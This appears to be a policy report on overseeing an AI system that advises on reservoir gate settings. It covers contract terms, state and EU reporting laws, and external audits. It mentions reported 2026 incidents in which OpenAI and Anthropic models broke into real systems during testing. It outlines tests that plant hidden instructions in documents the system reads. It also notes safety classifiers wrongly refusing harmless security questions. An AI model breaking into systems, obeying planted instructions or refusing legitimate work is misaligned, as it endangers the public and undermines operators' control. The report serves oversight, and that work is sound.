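The agency shouldn't rely on telling the system that it is in a drill. Anthropic's models received a similar assurance, and it was false. An engineer should disconnect the gate and check that commands don't reach it.

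Staff can test whether the system follows instructions in the data it reads by hiding harmless ones in documents, such as a line in a weather bulletin with an instruction to add a certain word to the next work order. If the system follows none of 300, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of about 1% on how often it follows instructions of that kind. This limit is a poor guide to an attacker's chance of success, because an attacker would keep trying different kinds until one worked.

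Safeguards can also cause problems. Fable 5.1's classifiers block some harmless cybersecurity requests. If an engineer asks about a suspicious command on the gate network during an attack, a refusal could waste minutes. The agency should therefore test such questions beforehand and keep a manual procedure. It also can't assume that results from the developer's own website apply to its system. On claude.ai, Anthropic's added safety instructions made Mythos 5.1 handle harmful requests better, but the reservoir's supplier may not use them.

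OpenAI wants governments to require each party to secure the systems it controls, whether it develops a model, hosts it, builds products on it or uses it. This division is sensible, but it can leave gaps between the parties. In all four Anthropic incidents, an outside partner had built the exercises, and no one noticed the open connection. For each connection between the model and the gate, the agency should name one person to check it.

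### What the contract should require

The agency depends on information that only the supplier or developer has, so it should secure access to that information before it buys. The most important terms are:

- Advance notice of any change to the model, its safeguards, its standing instructions or its tools. A version number isn't enough, because Fable and Mythos share the same trained model and behave differently.
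- The right to stay on a tested version for a fixed period, and to return to it if the new one performs badly.
- The current system card and risk report, with a statement of which version and which safeguards the developer tested.
- Prompt notice of serious incidents and near misses involving the same or a similar model, and of any safeguard that turns out not to have been running.
- Permission to run the agency's own tests, including planted faults and hidden instructions, and to share the results with other operators and the regulator.
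- Logs that the agency can keep and read for well over a year, stored where the AI system can't alter them.
- A plan for keeping the reservoir running if the supplier withdraws the model or suspends the service.

Sixty days' notice would be a reasonable minimum for testing a new version properly. If the new version runs alongside the old one for two weeks without controlling the gate, the agency can compare 1,344 pairs of proposals. The agency also needs time to rerun its standard cases, test the permissions and train the operators. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only 69 days after Fable 5.1. At that pace, an agency that adopted every release would be testing almost continuously, so the right to stay on an older version matters as much as the notice.

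Security fixes are an exception, because waiting 60 days could leave a known weakness open. The contract can allow the supplier to install an urgent fix at once, provided the system stays disconnected from the gate until the agency reruns a short set of tests.

A small water agency may not have the bargaining power to get these terms from a large developer. Its direct supplier is often a smaller company that buys access to the model, and that company can't promise the agency notice that it doesn't get from the developer. Several agencies could negotiate together, or the state could write the terms into its standard purchasing contract. If the supplier still refuses, the agency can limit the model to drafting work orders and summarising bulletins, and leave the gate settings to a program that changes only when the agency changes it.

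## What goes to the regulator, and what can it learn from it?

By the end of its assessment, the reservoir agency has a year of approval logs, 300 checked proposals, the results of 50 planted faults, a hazard analysis and a list of dismissed scenarios. SB 833 would have required it to send the state only a summary of the findings. The bill set no length or format for the summary.

A summary can be true and still leave out facts that the regulator could find only in the files behind it. Suppose the summary read: "Engineers checked 300 proposals and found no faults. Operators caught 90% of planted faults. The interlock's mechanism sticks only 1 time in 1,000." These statements are all true and would probably reassure an official in Sacramento. They omit that finding no faults in 300 proposals is consistent with 350 faulty proposals a year, that operators missed a third of the planted faults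 that broke an operating rule, and that the interlock shares a sensor with the AI system.

### What each authority receives

| Rule | What the authority receives | Who may see it | Can the authority demand the full record? | Can it order a fix? | Maximum penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 833 (not enacted) | Summary of the yearly assessment | Department of Technology | No | No | None |
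| California SB 53 | Summaries on internal use | Cal OES staff with a specific need | No | No | $1 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Summaries on internal use | Staff of the emergency agency and attorney general with a specific need | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Summaries on internal use | Authorised staff of the new office, and authorities it chooses to share with | Not directly, but it can write new reporting rules | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
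| EU code of practice and AI Act | The whole Model Report | AI Office | Yes | Yes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 833 would have exempted only the assessment summaries from public records requests, according to the text in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833 (McNerney)* (2025). The full assessments, kept in each agency's files, would apparently have remained subject to the ordinary public records rules, which have their own exceptions for sensitive material. The bill did not give the Department of Technology power to request the full assessments or act on them. The Governor, who oversees most state agencies, could have ordered a repair, but only if someone had first spotted the problem in the summary.

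Under SB 53, a developer publishes its findings about models it releases, and the confidential summaries it sends to Cal OES cover only internal use. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish their internal-use assessments too, but amendments replaced this with the summaries, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The reservoir agency can therefore read about the model it bought, but with gaps. ZwillGen notes that developers may redact their public reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Illinois and New York allow the same redactions. In both states a company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the redacted text for five years. Illinois also calls for the risk summaries to be machine-readable, so that outsiders can check claims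 about models more easily.

The agency will never see the internal-use summaries, which could contain the more worrying findings. According to the Carnegie Endowment, SB 53 requires companies to consider whether a model used internally might get around the controls meant to govern it. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 happened during the companies' own testing, before or apart from any use by customers.

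Developers submit the summaries through a secure portal, which the public can also use to report incidents (Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page has the link). According to Counsel Stack's copy of the law, Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers send, but the law doesn't require it to review the summaries. The law also lets Cal OES and the attorney general pass incident reports and employees' disclosures to the legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't mention the summaries. From 2027, Cal OES must also produce a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents. A warning in a summary could therefore stay with the few officials who have access to it.

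Cal OES may also struggle to interpret silence, which could mean that a company has made no assessment or has chosen a longer schedule.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the summaries similarly go to the state's emergency management agency. The text restricts access in nearly the same words, but it also mentions the attorney general's staff. The agency's own yearly report, due from 2029, can include any information the agency considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it can publish lessons from the summaries if it leaves out trade secrets and security details.

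New York's new office has more freedom. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets it pass the summaries to other government bodies and requires it to consider sending them to the attorney general. It could share a warning about a model with the state's water regulator, for example, and the copy would remain exempt from public disclosure. The text doesn't specify whether the office could use its rule-making power to demand complete assessments, but the power seems broad enough for it to try.

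None of the three states lets the body that receives the summaries order a developer to fix anything. The attorney general handles false statements, including those about catastrophic risk, and has to bring a civil action over them. In Illinois and New York, the receiving body can itself fine a developer $1,000 a day, but only in connection with a separate registration form that lists the developer's addresses, owners and contacts, for example if an address is false.

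The EU's AI Office receives much more. Under the code of practice, a developer gives it the entire Model Report, with redactions only where national security law requires them, and publishes at most a shortened version. The AI Act also lets the European Commission, which the office belongs to, request further documents, run its own tests on the model, and ask the company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a company that refuses or gives misleading answers. It has had these powers since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use them. A European water agency that uses the model to run its gates would still send nothing to the AI Office.

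### California's inventory of high-risk systems

An authority can only learn about a system if the organisation using it discloses it. California has tested this twice under a 2023 law that requires a yearly inventory of "high-risk" automated decision systems in state government.

In the first inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), none of the 198 state bodies that replied, including the prison and employment departments, reported a high-risk system. Yet the prison department had used COMPAS, a program that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, for at least a decade, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). The employment department had used a fraud detection system that paused benefits for 600,000 people at the end of 2020.

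The California Department of Technology published the second inventory, *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), in June 2026. This time it asked 182 agencies, and 175 answered. Four reported high-risk systems, and six of those systems were in use: three for prisoners and people on parole, two that look for cheating by university students, and one that looks for fraud in unemployment claims.

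According to CalMatters, the department told the legislature that it had found more systems because it examined the answers more thoroughly and met with agencies. That probably helped, but the interviews described in the inventory were with agencies that had *reported* a high-risk system. Such interviews can show that a system doesn't belong on the list, and six agencies withdrew seven systems after reconsidering. The interviews are much less likely to reveal a system at an agency that answered "none". The department let agencies add systems after the deadline, but the agencies still had to volunteer them.

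Two of the seven withdrawn systems were Caltrans systems that analyse traffic and vulnerable road users. Caltrans concluded that they inform general research and don't materially affect any individual. The department agreed, and under the law's definition they were probably right. An agency could leave the reservoir's AI system off the inventory for the same reason, even though a wrong gate setting could drown someone. None of the six systems in use operates infrastructure.

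SB 833 would have fixed part of this, because it covered any AI system that a state agency used to run critical infrastructure. But it would still have relied on each agency to identify its own systems. To check the agencies' answers, a department could compare them with purchase records and software licences, as an assessor does inside an agency, or interview a random sample of the agencies that reported nothing.

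The inventory also shows how little a reader can learn from a description of safeguards. The entries for the six systems describe validation studies, staff training and appeals, but none gives an error rate. The entry for Turnitin, which estimates whether a student's essay is AI-generated, mentions that outside studies have found false accusations, especially against people who aren't native speakers of English, but doesn't give the number of students affected. A summary of the reservoir's assessment in the same format would mention that the agency tests its operators but leave out the results.

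### Are the reports themselves a danger?

An earlier version of SB 833 would have required companies to report incidents to the state. TechNet, a trade association, argued that hackers could steal the reports and that keeping them with the state would create a national security vulnerability. The risk of theft applies to any store of safety information. TechNet also objected to a clause that let the state publish individual events on a website. Because companies would have had to report quickly, TechNet thought the government could shape public opinion before anyone had established the facts.

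The security argument is serious because a hundred yearly summaries, each listing unrepaired weaknesses at a dam or power station, would be extremely useful to an attacker. The break-ins by AI models in 2026 make their theft easier to imagine.

However, the agencies' own files already contain the same weaknesses, and a small water agency may protect its files less well than the state would. The argument is also about where the details are stored rather than whether the state should know them. The agency could send a summary of what might go wrong and whether a repair is overdue, and keep the network diagrams at the reservoir for an inspector to read there. That would require an inspector with a right to see them, which SB 833 didn't provide. TechNet's complaint about haste is weaker for a yearly summary, because the agency has months to establish the facts.

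People also write less candidly when the reader can punish them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including dams and nuclear power. It found that systems rarely both help an industry learn and hold companies accountable, because the two goals call for opposite designs. Its model of a system designed for learning is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, but the reporting system is run by NASA, which can't punish anyone and can guarantee anonymity to people who file reports.

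Safety summaries raise the same conflict as incident reports. Cal OES can't fine a developer, which should encourage candour. In New York the summary may end up with the attorney general, so a company's lawyers have a reason to keep it short. All three state laws excuse a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but they don't fully protect a company that truthfully reports breaking its own safety framework, because the state can penalise that violation.

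Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both goals may need a separate system for each. For the reservoir, operators could report near misses to a body that cannot punish, while the agency's director signs a yearly summary for a body with the power to do so.

They also warn that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. SB 833 would have put the Department of Technology in an awkward position, because the department would have received evidence of danger from a technology it was helping the state adopt. A 2023 executive order had given it a series of generative AI pilot projects.

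### Trust, and who verifies

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, accepts that SB 53 is a good first step but argues that it would be "woefully inadequate" as a national law. The group objects that nobody systematically checks whether a company has kept its commitments, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also objects that if a company finds that a system already in use poses a substantial catastrophic risk, SB 53 doesn't require the company to reduce that risk.

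The second objection is slightly overstated, because SB 53 makes companies follow their own frameworks. A company that has promised to withdraw a dangerous model can therefore face a penalty for leaving it on the market. But this duty exists only if the company wrote it into its framework, and the group points out that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The law also sets no minimum, so a company could state in its framework that it does almost nothing about these risks.

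The final version of New York's RAISE Act doesn't require reasonable safeguards or bar the release of models that pose unreasonable risks. The group held up the act as a better example because the version the legislature first passed did both, so its comparison is out of date. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, bringing the act closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

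Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53's "trust but verify" approach. They argue that regulating too early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to produce that evidence by making companies disclose how they manage risk. The Carnegie report says California now has to decide which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency. It also says the state needs better capacity to evaluate models, more information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research.

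Both sides want independent checks. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from a 2025 report to Governor Newsom on frontier AI, and Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes the same report's view that "transparency alone is insufficient". The two sides disagree about whether SB 53 already provides for such checks, and the text supports the critics. Cal OES can receive, store and review documents, but the law gives it no express right to see the assessment behind a summary. The Carnegie report is therefore more persuasive about the work still to be done than about how the law operates today.

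Its authors are well informed but not detached. One, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the 2025 report and now works at Anthropic. Another, Michael Chen, has joined Cal OES, which should at least help the office understand what it receives.

California has started to fill the gap. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that SB 813, another of McNerney's bills, creates a system of state-approved auditors that developers don't have to use. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how to make independent verification mandatory. Two days after that deadline, the state released what *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. These plans concern developers, so there would still be no one to check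 a summary from the reservoir.

### What a useful summary contains

A good summary gives an official enough information to decide whether to ask for the full record. For the reservoir, once the interlock has its own sensor, it could look like this:

| Field | What the agency might write |
|---|---|
| System and version | Gate advice system, supplier's version 3, in use all year. It proposes settings and can't move the gate. |
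| Scope | We assessed the gate, sensors, control room and operators. We did not assess how the developer trained the model, or the dam upstream. |
| Tests | Engineers checked 300 random proposals and found no faults. Operators caught 45 of 50 planted faults, but only 8 of the 12 that broke an operating rule. The interlock blocked all 40 dangerous commands sent with false level readings. |
| Worst credible scenarios | A surge could kill 60 people if the campsite is full. In a record flood, the system could keep the gate too far closed and the dam could overflow. |
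| Uncertainty | Up to about 350 proposals a year could be faulty. We can't estimate how likely an attack is. We have not tested the operators during a flood. |
| Unresolved findings | Operators miss too many rule violations. Opening the gate by hand in a power cut takes an hour, after a 90-minute drive. |
| Deadlines | New console display by 30 April, repeat test by 30 June, backup motor by 1 October. |
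| Signed by | The agency's director, by name, with the date. |

Every agency should fill in the same fields. If 40 water agencies name the same supplier and version, and one finds a dangerous fault, the department can warn the other 39 that day. It could also notice that the same finding has been "unresolved" for three years, or that a deadline has moved twice.

Agencies shouldn't be able to leave a field blank or write "none" without an explanation, because the regulator can't tell from either whether an agency looked for a problem, such as unsafe behaviour in floods, and found none, or hasn't looked. The first would be reassuring, but the second would be a reason to call the agency. Readers of California's first inventory couldn't tell which was the case.

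An attacker would most want the worst-scenario and unresolved-findings fields. In those fields, the agency can describe the consequence of the failure and the state of the repair without explaining how to cause the failure. The department can publish the remaining fields.

SB 833 would have had the oversight employee submit the summary. A director who can pay for repairs should sign it instead, because an employee who reports a missing backup motor may have no budget to buy one. The oversight employee should still be able to add a dissent that the director can't remove.

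## What does an external audit add to an internal assessment?

The director's signature makes a named person accountable for the reservoir's summary. But the official who reads it must trust the agency that the tests took place and that the engineers judged the results correctly. An external auditor can check both. She can also look for problems the agency left out, if her contract lets her go beyond the assessment.

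None of the laws and bills compared here would require an audit of a water agency's AI. Illinois will require audits of the largest developers starting in 2028. Lawmakers in California and New York have dropped similar requirements and then proposed new ones.

### From the agency's files to an opinion

An auditor checks the assessment without redoing all of it. She begins with its scope, because a test the agency never ran leaves no record to check. At the reservoir, she would compare the list of AI systems with purchase records, read the list of dismissed scenarios, and ask why the agency left out the dam upstream. The agency may have a good reason, such as having no right to inspect that dam, but readers of her report should know about the gap.

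Next she repeats some of the tests. Suppose an engineer on her team rechecks a random 60 of the 300 proposals without seeing the agency's verdicts. If he agrees that all 60 are sound, then at 95% confidence the agency's engineers overlooked faults in no more than 13 of the 300. A recheck of this size would very probably expose an agency that had made up its results, but it could easily miss the occasional fault that the agency's engineers overlooked. Even 13 faulty proposals in 300 would mean about 1,500 a year, more than four times the agency's limit of 350.

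The auditor can test the engineers better by planting faults for them as well as for the operators. If she slips 20 faulty proposals into the pile and the engineers catch all 20, she can be 95% confident that their true catch rate is above 86%. The limit then rises only from about 350 to about 405. She can plant these faults only if the agency hires her before the assessment begins.

The auditor should also attend the most important tests. For the interlock, she would choose the false level readings herself, so that nobody could prepare for them.

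Interviews can reveal problems that were never recorded. The auditor should talk to operators without their managers and ask about particular events, such as the last proposal they rejected. If an operator remembers three near misses and the log contains one, the agency's reporting doesn't work. An outsider may also question things that staff have come to see as normal, like the heavy drain flows at Oroville Dam.

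Her report ends with an opinion, and auditors normally state how much assurance it gives. With *reasonable assurance*, the auditor has enough evidence to state a conclusion directly, for example that, in her opinion, a trained person approved every gate movement during the year. With *limited assurance*, she has done less work and states only that she saw nothing to suggest otherwise. Neither level guarantees that the conclusion is correct. If she can't get enough evidence on a point, she should give no opinion on it. At the reservoir, she would probably have to give no opinion on floods, because nobody has tested the operators during one.

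### Following a framework and being safe

An auditor can give a developer or operator a clean opinion even though its system is dangerous. It depends on the question she has to answer:

| Question | What the auditor examines | A possible finding |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer follow its own framework? | The framework and the developer's records | It ran nine of the ten tests it had promised |
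| Is the framework good enough? | The framework, outside standards, and recent incidents and research | It requires no test for models that attack real systems by mistake |
| Is this system safe enough for this use? | The whole system, its surroundings and a limit on acceptable risk | Operators miss too many rule violations for the agency to rely on them in a flood |

Two of Anthropic's failures show what an external audit can catch and what it can miss. The company's classifiers had an 11-month gap that nobody noticed. Anthropic had said the safeguard was running when part of it wasn't, so an auditor could have found the gap by comparing the classifiers' logs with the record of conversations. Anthropic had also never tested for the conditions that led its models to break into real systems. An auditor who checked only whether the company ran its promised tests would have had no reason to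 notice that omission.

Audits of the first kind are also easiest to pass when the framework is vague. A promise to "consider appropriate testing", for example, is hard to break. California's SB 53 sets no minimum standard for frameworks, so an audit requirement added to it would have the same weakness.

Under SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, a "covered audit" can check an AI system or model against state law or assess it under an "advanced safety standard", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill. How much an audit under an advanced safety standard adds to an internal assessment will depend on the standards.

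StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the same package set up a state registry of AI auditors. These laws don't make audits compulsory, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests they do. Developers can choose whether to use SB 813's auditors, and the text of the registry bill in ETO AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* defines a covered audit as one that another state statute requires.

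### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to make audits of frontier developers compulsory. The Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315, which agrees on the main points with the account of the signed act in DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), sets these terms:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who | Large frontier developers |
| Start | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later, and every year afterwards |
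| Competence | The auditor must have experience of employing or hiring experts in the safety of frontier models, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards |
| Independence | Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the results |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict notes and copies |
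| Report | Whether the developer has "substantially complied"; any material deviations, with reasons and recommendations; a detailed assessment of internal controls; the methods, the staff involved and their conflicts of interest; the lead auditor's signature |
| Publication | Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state |
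| Records | The developer keeps the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years |

The external audit in Illinois SB 315 covers compliance only with the act's section on frameworks, although *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, describes it as covering the whole act. The frameworks section includes the release reports, the summaries on internal use and the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore report that a company's public claims don't match its test results, which would be more useful than confirming that the company reviewed a document on time. But the duty to report serious incidents to the state is in another section, so a company could fail to report one and still pass the audit.

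The act also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A company must retain an auditor each year and publish within 30 days of receiving the report. The framework becomes compulsory only on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who started that day would have almost nothing to examine. The first useful reports may not appear until 2029.

DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The developer redacts the report, and officials receive the same version as the public. Some secrecy is necessary, because a full audit of how a company protects its model could help someone steal it. There seems to be less reason to withhold the full report from the attorney general, who enforces the act.

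Companies have legal reasons to limit what an auditor writes down. The law firm Cooley warns its clients that an audit report may become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in lawsuits. It also advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. This is ordinary legal advice, but a lawyer who follows it will prefer an auditor who reports serious problems orally rather than in writing.

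### Clauses that lawmakers dropped, and what they propose now

California nearly required audits before Illinois did. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, included them. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended SB 53 to require a yearly outside audit of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The clause was gone by September, and the committee lists its removal first among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

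MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act, as introduced, also required auditors to verify compliance and developers to submit annual reports to the attorney general, but that an amendment removed these requirements. The California committee's July 2025 analysis says the bill that New York's legislature passed included audits, but its footnote links to an early amended text, so MultiState's account is probably right.

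Opponents of the clause mostly objected to cost and delay. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* called annual audits and similar requirements barriers to entry that would hurt upstart developers most. This objection has little force against the Illinois act, which exempts any company with revenue of $500 million or less.

A bill introduced in May in the New York State Senate (2026) would bring back yearly outside verification, with several improvements on Illinois's version. The verifier would have to say where a framework is too vague to check and whether the developer's redactions were lawful. The verifier, rather than the developer, would publish the summary, and the state could inspect the unredacted report on request. Developers could choose their own verifier until the end of 2028. From 2029 they could use only verifiers accredited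 by the state, which could also bar a verifier's staff from taking a job with a developer for some time afterwards.

California's newest proposal, AB 1, would have the state assign outside "embedded evaluators" to work inside developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Developers would also have to assess models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before release. The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, describes these requirements on her page *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (7 December 2026). According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), Cal OES could issue emergency orders to suspend a model's training, use or release.

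In *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) describes it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill but expects its drafters to fix some technical problems. If the state assigns the evaluator, a developer can't choose a lenient one, whereas none of the other proposals fully prevents developers from doing so.

The bill may never take effect in this form. A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek. The draft would also have the federal government license the organisations that large developers hire to audit them, according to DLA Piper. Illinois's act lets a developer comply with a federal law instead, but only if that law also requires independent audits that are at least roughly as strict.

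### Levels of assurance for a frontier developer

Reasonable and limited assurance come from accounting, where auditors have long-established standards for gathering evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate scale for AI developers, with four AI Assurance Levels. Its lead author works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes such audits.

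The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor must take on trust. At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine risks across the organisation, including how it makes safety decisions. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out that the company had materially deceived them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet.

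The scale would help a reader of an audit report judge how much to trust it. METR's short test of Claude Opus 5.5 gives a much weaker basis for trust than a months-long investigation with access to the company's records and staff would, even if neither found a serious problem. A customer who sees only the words "independently evaluated" can't tell which kind of audit was done.

It would also show how little support the highest claims currently have. If AAL-4 isn't feasible, no auditor can yet rule out that a developer has hidden a dangerous result.

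Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when one of them stops being true, for instance because the developer has changed the model. They would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with reviews after major changes and automated monitoring in between. The reviews after major changes would serve the same purpose as the triggers for an internal assessment.

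Many of the paper's contributors work at organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would gain work if developers accepted its proposals. The distinction between levels is still useful, and the admission that the top two aren't ready goes against the contributors' interest.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access before any law required it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

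OpenAI followed in mid-November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

An external evaluator who stays for months can see things that a short-term visitor can't, such as an unfavourable result that disappears from a later draft. This makes long engagements more useful than short tests before release, but much depends on their terms. An agreed scope lets the company influence which questions the evaluator asks, and a delay can mean that a warning comes out after the release it concerns.

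The comparison with bank examiners also overstates METR's power. An examiner works for a public authority that can impose penalties, and a bank can't dismiss her. METR can't impose penalties, and a company that volunteered for the arrangement could presumably end it. Embedded evaluators may also grow close to the people they work beside, and AB 1's evaluators would have the same problem even if the state assigned them.

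### Do outside checks find more?

The best evidence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial with 473 of these plants. Plants in the control group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate reports.

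Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that broke a standard, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations.

An external audit can be almost worthless when the audited company picks the auditor. The Illinois rule against tying an auditor's fee to the audit's results probably wouldn't have helped much in Gujarat, because an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to please the client even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the findings. Assigning auditors at random, as far as the number of qualified auditors allows, would address this more directly. The Gujarat trial introduced several reforms together, so it can't show which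 mattered most.

The Gujarat result applies well to AI auditors' incentives but less well to their measurements. The second team in Gujarat could get a correct reading by putting a probe in the chimney. Someone could similarly rerun an AI company's standard tests or check whether its classifiers were on. But nobody can remeasure the probability that a model will help cause a catastrophe, so auditors can't be paid according to how accurately they estimate it.

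American rules on company accounts are a closer parallel to SB 833. Managers of public companies must assess their own financial controls every year. Larger companies also need an outside auditor's opinion on those controls, but small ones, traditionally those with less than $75 million of shares in public hands, don't. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates the effects of this exemption between 2007 and 2014. Exempt companies saved an estimated $388 million in audit fees. But some failed to disclose weak controls and lost an estimated $719 million in earnings because they didn't fix them. Their share prices were also slow to reflect the problems, which delayed an estimated $935 million fall in market value.

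These figures are a better answer to the objection about cost than any principle, though they come from statistical models. Nobody audited the exempt companies' controls, so the researchers had to infer how many were weak. Bedard and Graham (2011) had more direct evidence, from the working papers of actual audits. Auditors, rather than the companies, had detected about three-quarters of the control weaknesses still unrepaired at the end of the year. This share probably overstates the auditors' contribution a little, because companies may have found and repaired other weaknesses earlier.

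For AI, this evidence supports auditing approvals, logs, access rights and other routine controls. It gives much less reason to think an auditor could spot a disaster that the company hasn't imagined. Auditors can learn about weak financial controls from thousands of examples, but AI catastrophes are too rare for that.

New York City has required outside audits of one kind of AI since July 2023, so the Illinois act is not the only US AI law with such a requirement, contrary to DLA Piper's description. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must obtain an independent bias audit within the year before use and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. Many of the other employers may not have used a covered tool, but the law leaves that judgement largely to them, and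 outsiders can't tell from a missing report whether an employer broke the law or had no covered tool.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforces the law. City officials had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The city had received only two complaints in about two years, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to its complaints line never reached the right department.

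The two sets of findings are unusually easy to compare because both teams looked at the same companies, although "potential" cases aren't proven ones. The comparison shows that a second review can find problems the first missed, even when a government regulator did the first. This applies almost equally to catastrophic risk, because the failures had little to do with hiring. Companies decided whether the law applied to them, and officials waited for complaints. Job candidates seldom know that a biased program rejected them, and campers below a dam wouldn't know about a weak interlock, so both groups are unlikely to complain.

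The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to combining an assessment like SB 833's with an external audit. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their "systemic" risks every year, such as harm to children or elections. An outside auditor then checks their compliance with the act and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will respond. Unlike the Illinois act, the EU act bars auditors that sold the platform related services in the previous year and limits them to ten consecutive years of auditing it.

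In the first reports, which platforms published in November 2024, auditors found breaches of individual obligations. Without a group of unaudited platforms for comparison, there is no way to tell how many of these breaches would have come to light anyway. The act requires "reasonable" and "effective" measures but doesn't define them, and platforms supply the benchmarks for judging their own compliance. This makes it easier for an auditor to confirm that a platform has a process for assessing a risk than to show that the risk is low, and an auditor of a frontier AI framework would have the same problem.

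The public also had to wait 15 months to read the first platforms' risk assessments, which were finished around August 2023. A frontier model would often be replaced in that time.

### Finding enough auditors

Few people can judge a frontier model's safety, and most of them work for developers or for a handful of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues rank expanding AI auditing quickly without lowering its quality among the most urgent problems, and suggest creating a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that inspects American accounting firms. If every state required yearly audits at once, experienced auditing firms that know little about AI would probably do many of them.

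The shortage is less severe for operators. An auditor at the reservoir needs to know whether the gate controller rejects an unapproved command, whether the second sensor really has its own power supply, and whether operators catch planted faults. A control engineer with some training in AI can test all three. Questions about the model itself belong in the developer's audit, and the agency could read the public version. DLA Piper notes that nobody yet knows how much these reports will affect customers. The reports will be of little use to a water agency if the developer redacts the findings on unreliable behaviour.

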